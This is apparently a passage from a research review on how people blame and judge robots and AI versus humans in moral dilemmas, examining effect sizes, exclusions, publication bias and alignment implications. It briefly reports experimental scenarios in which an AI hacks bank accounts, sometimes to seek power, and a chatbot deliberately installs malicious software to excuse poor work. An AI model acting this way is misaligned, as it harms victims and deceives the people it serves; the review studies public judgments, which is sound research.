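People's idea of a machine may also change over time. Malle and Scheutz expected responses to robots to shift as science, industry and the media changed how people think of robots. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people who once knew AI mainly from films have talked to a chatbot. This might lead them to judge machines more as they judge humans.

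Malle and colleagues reported a gap in permissibility in the oldest mining study, in 2015, but Chen and Xie found none in the newest, in 2025. Chatbots can't have closed the gap, because Komatsu and colleagues had already found almost none among their American participants in 2021, before ChatGPT.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to matter much either. It didn't significantly change how Chen and Xie's participants responded to the different versions of the story. In Ladak and colleagues' study, people more familiar with AI did not hold AI systems significantly more or less responsible, once the researchers accounted for how much mind people saw in the systems. But both studies compared people at a single point in time. If chatbots have changed the whole culture's idea of a machine, they may have changed it even for people who never use them.

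Some evidence supports one step in the proposed process. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and feeling after seeing its answers to three short prompts. Since perceived agency affects moral judgments, conversations with chatbots could change those judgments. The existing results don't show whether this impression lasts or carries over from a chatbot to a repair robot.

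Researchers have recently begun running experiments in which people judge systems like today's language models. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* uses a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. The table shows average blame out of 100.

| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
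| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| To hack the accounts | 74 | 50 |
| To seek power, and to hack the accounts for that purpose | 73 | 49 |

Blame depended on whether the AI chose the crime, but giving the AI its own goal made no further difference. The described level of autonomy may therefore matter only up to a point.

In another experiment, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that plans the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the language model 70 points of blame and the tool 79. They gave the user 28, down from 50 in the version with a single AI, although the user had done the same thing in both. The researchers recruited participants for each version separately, so part of the drop may reflect who took part. Still, the result suggests that what people judge as "the AI" in a story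 about a modern system depends on whether the writer presents the software as one agent or two.

None of these experiments can show whether attitudes have changed since 2015, because they use new stories as well as new machines. Even the mining studies of 2015 and 2025 used different methods. The earlier participants read plain text, while Chen and Xie's saw an illustration and came from a sample that roughly matched the U.S. population. Chen and Xie also didn't ask about blame, so their results can't show whether the extra blame for robots that do nothing has changed.

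A fairer test would repeat the original text word for word and recruit participants the same way each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the permissibility gap between two years, researchers would need roughly 660 people judging each agent in each year. A change would still not prove that chatbots caused it, since real robots, films and news about accidents would have changed too. "State-of-the-art" also describes a different robot now than it did in 2015, so researchers should ask participants in each year to describe the robot they pictured.

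## How large the effect is after small samples, exclusions and publication bias

Two experiments with the same story and the same robot can produce different results. Small samples make estimates erratic, and researchers have often excluded participants who refuse to blame a robot. Experiments that found no effect may not have been published. These problems matter most for blame in the mine story, where the agent-by-decision interaction ranges from medium-sized to barely detectable.

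### The mining experiments on one scale

Researchers usually report an interaction as an F statistic, which compares the variation that the interaction explains with the variation left among individual participants. F rises with the number of participants, so a large F can come from a small effect in a big sample. For an experiment with four groups of similar size, this formula converts F into Cohen's d:

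d = 2 × √(F ÷ df)

In the second of the 2015 experiments by Malle and colleagues, the effect size d was about 0.55. This comes from the formula d = 2√(F/df), where F was 11.6 and the degrees of freedom (df), the number of participants minus the number of groups, were 155.

This d is half as large as the difference most readers will have in mind. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, acting raised blame 8 points more for the human than for the robot. That difference is slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation, but the formula gives 0.14 (they report 0.15) because it compares the average of two groups with the average of the other two, which halves the difference. An interaction of 0.15 is therefore less trivial than a gap of 0.15 between two groups.

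The table shows the interaction in blame for seven comparisons between a human and a robot in the mine story. In 2016, Malle and Scheutz also tested other machines and a second wording, but the rows for that year cover only the human and the mechanical or unpictured robot. The calculation for those rows uses the approximate number of people who read those versions in place of df. The d for the second 2016 experiment is estimated from average ratings because the paper gives no F for it.

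| Experiment | Participants compared | Interaction (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, second experiment | 159 | 0.55 |
| 2016, first experiment | about 160 | 0.39 |
| 2016, second experiment | up to 470 | 0.07 |
| 2016, third experiment, without pictures | about 120 | 0.34 |
| 2016, third experiment, with pictures | about 120 | 0.32 |
| 2021, first experiment | 464 | 0.18 |
| 2021, second experiment | 1,134 | 0.14 |

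In every row, acting raised blame more for the human than for the robot. Weighted by number of participants, the estimates average about 0.2, with a margin of error of roughly 0.08. That margin is right only if all seven comparisons measured the same effect, which is doubtful because the experiments differ in country, pictures and how the agent stops the train. Scheutz and Malle reported a similar figure, 0.25, for their series of American studies, but some of those studies may already be in the table, so their figure isn't fully independent confirmation.

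Malle and Scheutz worked on all seven comparisons. Komatsu's 2016 study with Japanese students, Hidalgo and colleagues' replication of the original story and Zhang and colleagues' first trolley experiment did not find a significant interaction of this kind. Their results don't rule out an effect of 0.2, but they give some reason to suspect that an average over all research groups would be lower.

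### Similar numbers, opposite directions

The formula discards the direction of an effect, because F is never negative. In the drone experiments by Malle and colleagues, the interactions were 0.22 in the first study and 0.26 in the second. These are close to the 0.25 from the mine experiment, but the effects run in the opposite direction, so they don't replicate it. In the mine experiment, refusing to act reduced blame more for the human than for the robot. In the drone experiments, the human pilot got more blame than the machines for refusing to launch and less for launching.

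Sorting the decisions by popularity instead of by action doesn't make the signs of the effects agree, because holding back was the unpopular choice in both stories. A reviewer who averaged the effects without their signs would report a consistent effect of about 0.2 across both stories, but the effects would largely cancel if the signs were kept.

In the ventilator experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, the difference between reactions to a human and a machine also depended on the decision. But participants rated approval instead of blame, and the robot lost approval mainly when it acted, so this result shouldn't be averaged with the mine results either.

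Other effects aren't interactions. In the first experiment of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human ones for crashes, with a converted d of about 0.35. This is a main effect of the agent, and the drivers in the stories didn't choose between acting and holding back, so comparing this figure with the one for mines doesn't show that the asymmetry is larger for cars.

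### What 159 participants can detect

If the true interaction is 0.25, an experiment with 159 participants has about a 35% chance of finding it statistically significant. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance, which takes about 500 participants. If the true interaction is 0.15, the chance with 159 participants drops to about 16%, and an 80% chance takes roughly 1,400. The comparisons in the table with fewer than 500 participants were therefore too small to detect an interaction of 0.25 reliably, and even the largest of the seven was too small to detect one of 0.15 reliably.

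Low power also means that significant results tend to overestimate the effect. The standard error of d, which is the typical size of its chance error, is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants. With 159 participants that is 0.16. A result has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so an experiment of this size needs a d of at least 0.31. If the true d is 0.25, every significant result in the right direction overestimates it.

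Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, which statisticians sometimes call the winner's curse. If the true d were 0.25, significant results from studies with 159 participants would average about 0.42, and about one in twelve of them would be 0.55 or higher. If the true d were 0.15, they would average close to 0.4, more than two and a half times the true effect.

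Small samples lead to overestimates when people pay attention to an experiment because its result was significant. The average over all experiments is still correct, because the nonsignificant results come out too low. First reports are especially prone to being overestimates, since other teams are more likely to repeat and cite a surprising difference than a null result. Nothing suggests that Malle and colleagues would have withheld a null result in 2015, but fewer people would have built on it.

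The first estimate, 0.55, was also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.86, which just includes the later series' average of 0.25. The later experiments show that the true effect is probably near the bottom of that range, but they don't show that the first result was a false positive.

A large total sample can hide small groups. Malle and Scheutz recruited 633 people for their first 2016 experiment but spread them over 32 versions of the story, with about 20 people in each. They described the second experiment as a failure to replicate and added that a true effect will occasionally produce a nonsignificant result. "Occasionally" understates how often this happens. With 120 to 160 people in a comparison and a true interaction of 0.25, about two thirds or more of the results should be nonsignificant.

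Detecting an interaction takes more participants than detecting a simple gap. Suppose people blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing, and blame the two equally for acting. Showing that the gap for inaction is larger than the gap for action takes about four times as many participants in total as showing that the gap for inaction exists. The experiment needs four groups instead of two, and each group must be twice as large because the estimate of the second gap adds its own error. This helps to explain why Komatsu and colleagues' first experiment found a significant gap for inaction but an interaction that just missed significance.

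### Participants who refuse to blame a robot

Many people who read about a machine refuse to judge it morally. In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of these readers refused to treat the machine as a target of blame, and about half as many refused to judge whether its act was wrong. In Komatsu and colleagues' first experiment, 16.3% of those who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment. In their second, 18.7% of the Japanese readers and 25.1% of the American readers did.

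The share of participants who refuse to judge a machine depends on the machine. In the drone experiment, 51% refused to judge the drone and 29% refused to judge the AI, so Malle and colleagues could compare verdicts from only 49% of one group and 71% of the other. Those verdicts looked similar, but they might have differed if no one had been excluded.

The researchers identify these participants with a program that searches the written explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine," and people then check its choices. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, the program and the human coders agreed on 97% of the American explanations and 92% of the Japanese ones. Most explanations contain no refusal, so the program and a coder could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for the American sample and 0.69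 for the Japanese one. The lower agreement in the Japanese sample makes the comparison of refusal rates between the countries somewhat less secure.

There is a good argument for leaving these people out. Participants who set the slider to zero for the repairman usually mean that he did nothing blameworthy, but those who set it to zero for the robot may mean that blaming a robot makes no sense, whatever it did. Averaging the two kinds of zero would make people look lenient toward robots when some had declined to judge. Malle and Scheutz therefore think the remaining participants give the cleanest comparison between human and robot.

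In their first experiment, average blame among people who saw a single drawing was 38.7 for the human and 27.8 for the mechanical robot (p = .054). The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had rejected the robot as a target of blame.

But the rule can remove people only from the group that reads about a robot, because nobody in the human group is asked to blame one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, and removing a particular kind of person from one of them undoes this. For example, people who refuse to blame robots might also be slow to blame anyone for a tragic choice. The people left in the robot group would then be harsher, on average, than those in the human group, and the robot would get more blame even if everyone judged the two agents alike. Nobody has reported how the excluded people judge humans, so the bias could also run the other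 way.

### How much the exclusions could matter

Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on the exclusion rule. They left out 151 (21%) of the 703 people who read about the robot. The last column of the table shows what average blame would have been if these people had all given the robot zero blame and had been split evenly between the two decisions.

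| | Human | Robot, refusers left out | Robot, refusers counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for acting | 41.2 | 42.4 | 33.3 |
| Blame for not acting | 14.3 | 23.7 | 18.6 |
| Difference | 26.9 | 18.7 | 14.7 |

The robot's extra blame for doing nothing would fall from 9.4 points to 4.3, or from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.17, so more than half of the best-known result in this literature could depend on the exclusions. People would also blame the robot 8 points less than the human for acting, instead of about the same amount. Averaged over both decisions, they would no longer blame the robot more than the human.

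Including the refusers changes the interaction in the other direction, raising the difference between the human and robot figures in the last row from 8.2 points to about 12. Counting a fifth of the answers as zero lowers blame by more points where it was high to begin with, which narrows the robot's gap between acting and not acting. If the refusers behaved as the table assumes, the exclusion rule can't have created the interaction.

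Refusals may not be spread evenly, though. In Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, they were about a quarter more common when the agent did nothing than when it intervened. With that imbalance, the interaction in the table would be 10 to 11 points, still more than the published 8. All these figures are illustrative, because some refusers will have given the robot some blame. The true averages for the whole sample probably lie between the two robot columns.

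In the drone paper, Malle and colleagues defend the rule with a similar argument. They write that most of the excluded participants gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would lower its average without changing how canceling compares with launching. This holds when a machine gets about equal blame for both decisions, as in that story, but not exactly in the mine story, where the robot gets more blame for acting.

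Malle and Scheutz also ran their analyses with and without the refusers. The interaction in blame stayed the same in the first experiment, and for the pictures in the third, its p-value went from .08 to .06. Changes this small support the view that the interaction doesn't depend on the exclusion rule.

The exclusions may, however, explain part of the change in the researchers' theory. In 2015, Malle and colleagues analyzed all 159 participants in the second experiment and found that people blamed the robot 20 points less than the human for acting. By 2021, that difference had vanished, though some of it reappears in the last column of the table. People who refuse to blame a robot lower its score for acting, so a team that keeps them will tend to find people more lenient toward a robot that makes the sacrifice. This alone can't explain a 20-point gap, but because the method changed, the difference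 between early and late results can't all be attributed to a change in people's answers.

Researchers could avoid the problem by asking all participants whether a robot can deserve blame before assigning them to an agent, then excluding the same kind of person from both groups. The question might make participants think harder about robots, so it would be better to ask it in a separate survey some days earlier. Reporting results with and without the refusers takes little extra work, and Malle and Scheutz have already shown how to do it.

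Excluding refusers is also debatable, because the rule covers people who shift the blame to a robot's designers, and that is a judgment about who is at fault. Leaving them out makes sense when studying how people who accept robots as moral agents judge them, but a study of how the public judges robots should include them and treat a refusal by a fifth of participants as one of the main differences between judging a robot and judging a man.

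### Looking for missing studies

Publication bias is hard to see directly because unpublished studies are hard to find, so researchers look for signs of it in the published ones.

One method is the funnel plot, which shows each study as a dot, with its effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by measuring whether effects grow as precision falls. Both methods need studies of varied sizes, commonly at least ten. They can also mislead, since small studies sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as a more vivid story.

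A selection model includes an explicit assumption about which results get published, such as that a nonsignificant result has only some fraction of a significant result's chance of publication. The analyst then estimates that fraction together with the true average effect. If the fraction is a quarter, the model treats each published nonsignificant result as representing four. The method requires a fair number of results on both sides of the significance threshold and a realistic assumption about what editors and authors reject.

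The p-curve uses only significant results. If there is no effect, a significant p-value is as likely to fall between .04 and .05 as between 0 and .01, so 20% of the significant values should be below .01. If the effect is real, small values are more common. About 45% of significant values should be below .01 with 35% power, and almost three quarters should be with 80% power. When researchers try several analyses until one gives a significant result, values tend to bunch just under .05. The method needs one exact p-value from each independent study, for the hypothesis the study set out to test. It can't show how many null results are missing.

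There are too few mining experiments for any of these methods to be conclusive. The four comparisons with 160 or fewer participants all gave an interaction of at least 0.32, and the three larger ones gave 0.18 or less. A funnel plot of these results would be lopsided in the way expected from publication bias. However, two of the three larger comparisons are the 2021 experiments, in which most participants were Japanese and the researchers excluded the refusers, so sample size isn't the only difference.

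Two other checks are more reassuring. If the true interaction were 0.2 throughout, about three of the seven comparisons should have been significant, and three were. If the team had been hiding nonsignificant results, there should be more significant ones than an effect of that size can explain. The significant interactions also don't cluster just under .05, unlike those in Sundvall and colleagues' early lifeguard experiments. Their p-values are about .001, .014 and .02 in the mine story, and .003 and .017 in the drone story.

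Malle and Scheutz reported their second 2016 experiment in full although it had failed, citing new standards of transparency. Other results are harder to find, such as the experiment with 199 people in Scheutz and Malle's early draft, which found no difference in blame or wrongness between human and robot. If the true interaction was 0.25, an experiment of that size had only about a 42% chance of detecting it, so the null result is only weak evidence against the effect. A reviewer should still include it. Unpublished results can also favor the asymmetry. Komatsu and colleagues cite Malle's unpublished data from 266 people to support their own finding about inaction, which is a different kind of selection.

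### What the meta-analyses cover

No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the experiments in which observers blame a human or a machine, or say what each is permitted to do. Several recent reviews cover related questions, and readers could easily mistake their results for an answer to this one.

The closest meta-analysis is *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025). It covers 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to an artificial one that performs equally well, and it pools 146 of them. In the twelve studies that measured how responsible people held the partner for an outcome, they held artificial partners less responsible than human ones by an average of 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.72).

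This effect is larger than the interaction in the mine, but it measures something different. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants interacted with the partner or imagined doing so, which excluded studies in which people only read about a stranger at a railway switch. Their measure also combines credit for good outcomes with blame for bad ones. Giving a chatbot little credit for a success lowers the average just as giving it little blame for a failure does, so the average can't show whether people are lenient toward machines.

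The results of the twelve studies vary a good deal, and about 82% of that variation comes from differences between their true effects rather than chance. If the studies were about equally precise, a new one could plausibly find anything from a reduction of 1.2 standard deviations to a slight increase. Part of the variation depends on the method. The reduction was 0.63 standard deviations in nine online studies, where people imagined the interaction, and 0.19 and not significant in three laboratory studies with a live interaction. Almost all the research on moral dilemmas also asks people to imagine a situation. If real encounters shrink differences in blame as well, the dilemma experiments overstate how differently people would treat an actual robot.

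Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias with funnel plots and a version of Egger's test wherever they had at least ten studies, and concluded that the risk was minimal. They had twelve studies on responsibility, just above that minimum, and the test often misses bias in a set that small. The average sample in the review was 164 people, almost the same as in the second mining experiment of 2015. Many of these studies would therefore have had little power to detect a small effect.

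They also report that people showed less "moral engagement" with artificial partners (a difference of 0.38). This describes the participants' own conduct, such as whether they felt guilty about how they treated the partner, so it isn't evidence that people hold the machine to a lower standard. The estimate comes from eight studies, too few for their check for publication bias.

Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, drew on 354 studies of customer service. Customers saw automated agents as less warm than human ones (d of about 0.52, converted from a correlation) and slightly less competent (about 0.27). The competence gap disappeared for tasks that might embarrass the customer and grew when bystanders were watching. These findings don't measure blame, but they matter here because expectations of a machine's competence are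 one possible reason for disapproving of its decisions, and those expectations evidently change with the task.

Miederer and colleagues looked for unpublished work, wrote to authors for missing data and concluded that publication bias was "not a major problem." They used funnel plots, a check on precision and the fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished null results needed to make the average effect nonsignificant. If that number is high, missing studies are unlikely to have created the whole effect, but the published average could still be too large, because far fewer missing studies could halve it.

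*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of when people see machines as moral agents. Few of these measured moral agency directly, so Tok and colleagues also counted signs of it, including blame. They conclude that people grant machines an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency, and that appearance, human-like behavior, culture and high stakes all affect it. Their abstract reports no average effect and no test for publication bias. Treating blame as a sign of moral agency also makes the review less useful here, since people may blame a robot more because they see it as more of an agent or because they excuse it less. The mining experiments were meant to tell such explanations apart.

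A meta-analysis of the blame experiments would be feasible now. Researchers would have to record which agent got more blame for each decision, so that they don't count opposite effects as agreement, and analyze blame separately from approval and wrongness. To measure how much the effect has shrunk, they would also have to apply the same exclusion rule to the 2015, 2016 and 2021 data. They couldn't do this with published averages, so the original teams would have to share the individual ratings, including those from participants they excluded.

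## What alignment and policy arguments can take from these studies

Even a precise average from such a meta-analysis would be more useful for some purposes than for others. A hospital might want to predict how the public will react if its software misjudges a patient, the software's designers might want to know which patient it should put first, and a court might have to decide who pays after a death. Writers on AI cite the same experiments for all three purposes, although each calls for different evidence.

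### Predicting how people will react

To predict public reaction, a company doesn't need to know whether people's judgments are right or why people make them. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, by 0.36 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random person who judged the robot would assign more blame than a random person who judged the human about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Even an effect this small can be useful to a company because it could produce a noticeable shift among a million customers, though it reveals little about any one of them.

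However, an argument has to be right about whether people blame the particular product more or less than a human. People tend to blame a lone automated car more than a human driver, but they blamed a farm robot less than a farm worker, so a carmaker and a tractor maker can't rely on the same study.

Public reactions can also affect companies that did nothing wrong. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI's misconduct changes people's opinion of other AIs. In their first experiment, about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software for its work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave well or badly, and how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were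 to do so. The misconduct lowered their opinion of both the assistant and its group, and the effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. An AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, while a human's did not lower their opinion of humans. The difference isn't very surprising, since people have met many humans and one bad human assistant adds little to what they know. The result still gives a company some reason to worry about misconduct by a competitor's chatbot.

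Participants judged the chatbot itself more harshly than the human in the first experiment, but judged the AI less harshly in the second. Between the two experiments, Manoli and colleagues had given the assistant a name and a more general label. If changes that small can reverse the result, a company should test reactions to its own product, in the words customers will hear, before it relies on a published average.

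### When people want different values from an AI

Designers need firmer evidence because they choose what the machine will do, possibly for every copy of it. A difference between how people judge humans and machines matters to designers mainly if it changes which option people favor. The difference also has to persist when the wording changes.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. A value fork is a case in which people want an AI to act on different values than they would want a human to act on in the same position. Kneer and Viehoff argue in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025) that value forks make alignment harder. In *Value Forks* (2025), Kneer asks which values an AI should have if values depend on the type of agent.

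According to Chen and Xie, much alignment research takes the way humans would act as the benchmark for a machine. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program observes what people do, infers which goals would explain their behavior and adopts those goals. If people want a machine to act differently from a human, the program could infer the human goals perfectly and still do something people don't want it to do. More data on human behavior wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how people want a machine to act.

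Kneer and Viehoff's evidence includes decisions about scarce resources. In Chen and Xie's summary, people more often thought an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than thought a human should. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that would give one patient twelve more years of life or another patient ten. Giving it to the first patient produces the most welfare, while drawing lots gives both a chance. If the result extends to this case, more people would want an AI to draw lots than would want a doctor to.

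Many readers drew the opposite conclusion from the mining experiments, that people want machines to produce the best total outcome. In Kneer's own example of a value fork, the AI also maximizes utility while the human follows moral rules. Designers who assume this is what people want when building triage software could move it further from what they actually want.

Some language models already leaned toward maximizing welfare over fairness in early 2025. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which models acted as planners dividing up goods that can't be split, sometimes with money to even things out. The researchers call the models "stubborn welfare-maximizer agents" unless explicitly told to ensure fairness. The tests compared the models' preferences with people's own preferences, not with what people want an AI to do. If Kneer and Viehoff are right,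 people want an AI to give fairness even more weight, so the models would fall further short of that standard. Newer models may behave differently.

People may want fairness from an AI because they expect software to be impartial. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues studied how people perceive computer programs and human staff when either decides which patients get limited care. They described these perceptions in terms of four qualities: agency, emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. A patient who values a program for its lack of bias may also think it should give every patient an equal chance. In that case, the different standard for machines would come from a belief about the software rather than a separate moral value, and learning that the software was biased should weaken that standard. Researchers could test this by telling some participants about the program's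 record.

The size of a value fork also affects how much harder it makes alignment. If support for maximizing welfare fell from 80% for a human to 70% for an AI, a designer who follows the majority would build the same machine under either standard. If it fell from 55% to 45%, the designer would have to choose between the two standards. The finding that people "more often" want fairness from an AI fits both cases.

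Value forks are a more serious problem for a system that learns by copying what people do than for one trained on people's ratings of its own answers. Developers train many language models partly on such ratings. The raters are judging an AI, so if they want different conduct from it than from a human, their ratings may already reflect that.

Kneer distinguishes whether people have value forks from whether they should. A different standard for an AI might be justified because it can process more information than a doctor, or because the same program makes the same choice in a thousand hospitals. Whether those are good reasons doesn't depend on how many participants accept them.

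### Human, machine or designer

Chen and Xie think comparing humans with machines leaves out the people who build the machines. They distinguish three targets for alignment: how a human should act in a situation, how an AI should act, and how a designer should program an AI to act. People may judge the designer by a stricter standard, because an engineer has time, resources and colleagues to consult, while a repairman at a switch has only seconds to decide.

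In Chen and Xie's mine experiment, fewer people wanted engineers to program a robot to make the sacrifice than wanted the ordinary robot to make it. A language model classed 27% of the reasons people gave about the engineers as deontological, compared with 17% of those about the ordinary robot. Chen and Xie conclude that a machine could satisfy people's norms for machines and still seem inappropriate to them once they learn that somebody programmed it to behave that way.

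The evidence for three separate targets is weaker than the argument implies. Participants were 8 points less likely to want the engineers to program the sacrifice than to want the repairman to make it, a difference that just missed significance (p = .058). They also gave similar answers about the engineers and about a robot that engineers had programmed. Mentioning programming may therefore have caused the shift, regardless of whom participants were judging. If so, people may have no special norm for designers, but a single norm for machines that looks different when they remember that people design machines.

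A designer who follows the majority would also reach the same decision in the mine with any of the three targets, because most participants favored diverting the train in every version of the story. The choice of target affects the decision only where opinion is more evenly divided. In Komatsu and colleagues' chute experiment, for example, a bare majority of the Japanese participants would allow a robot to sacrifice the miner, but most would not allow a human to.

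If people do judge the machine and its engineers differently, a company has good reason to prefer answers from people who know that engineers programmed the machine. Every robot has designers, and investigators will probably ask what they intended after a fatal accident. A policy that people accept only while they forget about the engineers is unlikely to remain acceptable to them during such an investigation.

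The meaning of "programmed" is less clear for current AI. Chen and Xie did not tell participants whether engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data. They suggest that people may judge written rules more strictly because rules seem more deliberate than behavior that no individual fully controls. A language model learns most of its behavior from data, so its developers may never have decided what it should do at a railway switch. It is unclear whether people would still hold those developers to the stricter standard, and this matters more for today's systems than the difference in how people judge a repairman and a robot.

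### From what people judge to what a machine should do

Even if a large survey showed beyond doubt that people want triage software to put fairness first, we would still need an argument that the software should do so.

One such argument is about legitimacy, because an AI that allocates care or drives on public roads affects people who never agreed to its rules. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), asks who has the right to choose AI's principles, and on what basis. Google DeepMind (2020), presenting the same work, favors democratic methods such as voting and broad deliberation, because they reflect the value of equality and could give the principles widespread legitimacy.

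That is an argument for public decisions, and a psychology experiment is not a public decision. Participants usually read a short story alone, answer at once and have no reason to think anyone will design a machine around their answers. Voters know they are deciding something, can hear the opposing case first and can reverse the decision later. Gabriel also wants AI to be able to take account of animals and people not yet born. Neither group can take part in a survey, so its results reflect their interests only as far as the participants care about them.

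Acceptance is a more practical consideration. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on blame for medical AI, warns that people may see rules as arbitrary or unfair, and stop complying, if the rules assign responsibility in ways that make no sense to them. People could react the same way to a machine's behavior. Patients who distrust a triage program might hide symptoms or go elsewhere, and the program would then do less good even if its principles were sound. This is a reason to avoid behavior that most people firmly reject, but a weak reason to copy a preference that 55% of people hold.

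Arguments that rely on these judgments also need them to be stable. In the mine story, adding one sentence about engineers changed them. Another of Chen and Xie's results, from an exploratory analysis, suggests that people's general views about AI depend on what they have just read. At the end of the survey, participants rated how much purity should matter when judging human behavior and when judging AI. Those who had read about the repairman rated it 1.9 points higher for AI than for humans on a five-point scale, while those who had read about the ordinary robot rated it 1.3 points higher. The question about humans mentioned sacred standards and the one about AI mentioned human dignity, so the gap between the two ratings means little. But the stories were assigned at random, and the difference of about half a point between the groups (p = .002) is a large effect for one short story.

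Even stable judgments can conflict. In the same experiment, 29% of participants thought that the agent should not divert the train. People who cared more about purity were more likely to oppose the sacrifice, and people who cared more about proportion between actions and consequences were more likely to support it, so the disagreement evidently came at least partly from their values, not just from misreading the story. Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that leading alignment methods don't deal adequately with such disagreement. They examine crowdsourcing values from the public, training on human ratings and training on a written set of principles, and conclude that none of these gives enough reason to believe that a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to act on it.

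*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, citing the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about what people do or think can't by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. It adds, following Isaiah Berlin, that human values are too different in kind to measure on a common scale. Averaging blame or approval ratings assumes such a scale.

Hume's point is correct, but survey results can support a conclusion about how a public service's AI should act if we add a moral premise, such as that the service shouldn't act in ways that most of its users find wrong. That premise needs its own defense, and it won't hold everywhere. In Sundvall and colleagues' lifeguard experiments, people strongly preferred rescuing an innocent fisherman to rescuing two drunk motorboaters. A coastguard could accept that finding and still build a robot that ignores fault, because rescuers have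 no time to establish who caused a crash and no authority to punish anyone for it.

There are also reasons to distrust some of the intuitions themselves. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that people hold certain moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, which is no evidence that the beliefs are true. People's horror at pushing a man off a footbridge by hand might be an example. If so, a designer shouldn't assume that a robot has to share it. But evolution probably shaped people's concern for saving lives as well, so it is hard to know which intuitions to distrust. Dale and Saad propose a "parliamentary approach" to alignment, a term that in philosophy usually means giving weight to several moral views instead of trusting one.

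The experiments can still support a more modest conclusion, that designers owe people an explanation for going ahead with a behavior those people consistently object to across countries, samples and wordings. Few of the human-robot asymmetries are that consistent. People's lower approval of a machine than of a human for turning off a coma patient's ventilator comes close, but even that difference nearly disappeared when the robot was competent. The right response might therefore be to prove that the machine is competent rather than to forbid it from making the decision.

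### Who answers for the harm

Liability rules need evidence that holds across many kinds of accident, but whether people blame a machine more or less than a human differs between a car crash and a polluted farm. The average size of the difference also has limited relevance, because a court normally orders a company to pay when the company failed in a duty or a statute makes it liable, and neither depends on how much blame people would assign on a rating scale. The experiments bear more directly on the worry that companies could avoid criticism by presenting their AI as a kind of person.

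Joo tested this in three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024). In the first, 180 people read about AI misconduct based on real incidents, such as a photo program labeling pictures of African Americans as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have on a seven-point scale. Each extra point went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. This was only a correlation, so Joo then varied how human the AI seemed.

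In the second study, some participants read about a program that decides who gets a vaccine first, or one that censors news. Others read about the same program described as "Tay," a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. The 163 participants rated each party's fault from 1 to 7. Those who read about Tay blamed the AI about 0.7 points more (p = .02), but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government significantly less, and if anything blamed them slightly more.

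The third study again asked participants to assign shares of 100%. In its scenario, a video service's AI had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Some of the 101 participants were told that the AI was named "Tony," could make intentional decisions and played the guitar. They gave the AI a larger share than the other participants did (d = 0.35) and the company a smaller one (d = 0.34). However, the p-values of .04 and .045 come from one-sided tests. The usual two-sided tests would give about .09 for both, so neither result would be significant.

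Blame therefore moved away from the company only when participants had to divide a fixed total, where giving more to the AI means giving less to others. Joo acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the measure and calls them an initial indication. Even in the third study, participants held the company more responsible than Tony.

A fixed total is sometimes realistic, though. When several parties cause an injury, a court may have to divide the compensation among them. But an AI has no money, so any share that jurors mentally assign to it would leave the victim undercompensated unless a human or a company paid it. Fines and public criticism have no fixed total, so the second study is the better guide to them. That study found no sign that a friendly name protects the company. In Kneer and Christen's war-crime experiment, people instead held the general more responsible when he had sent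 an AI.

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments on whether human oversight changes who gets the blame. An AI triage system called Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operates it, the hospital's IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three kinds of oversight:

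- With a human in the loop, the system's decisions take effect only if the nurse authorizes them.
- With a human on the loop, the nurse steps in only when necessary.
- With the human out of the loop, nobody controls the system once it is running.

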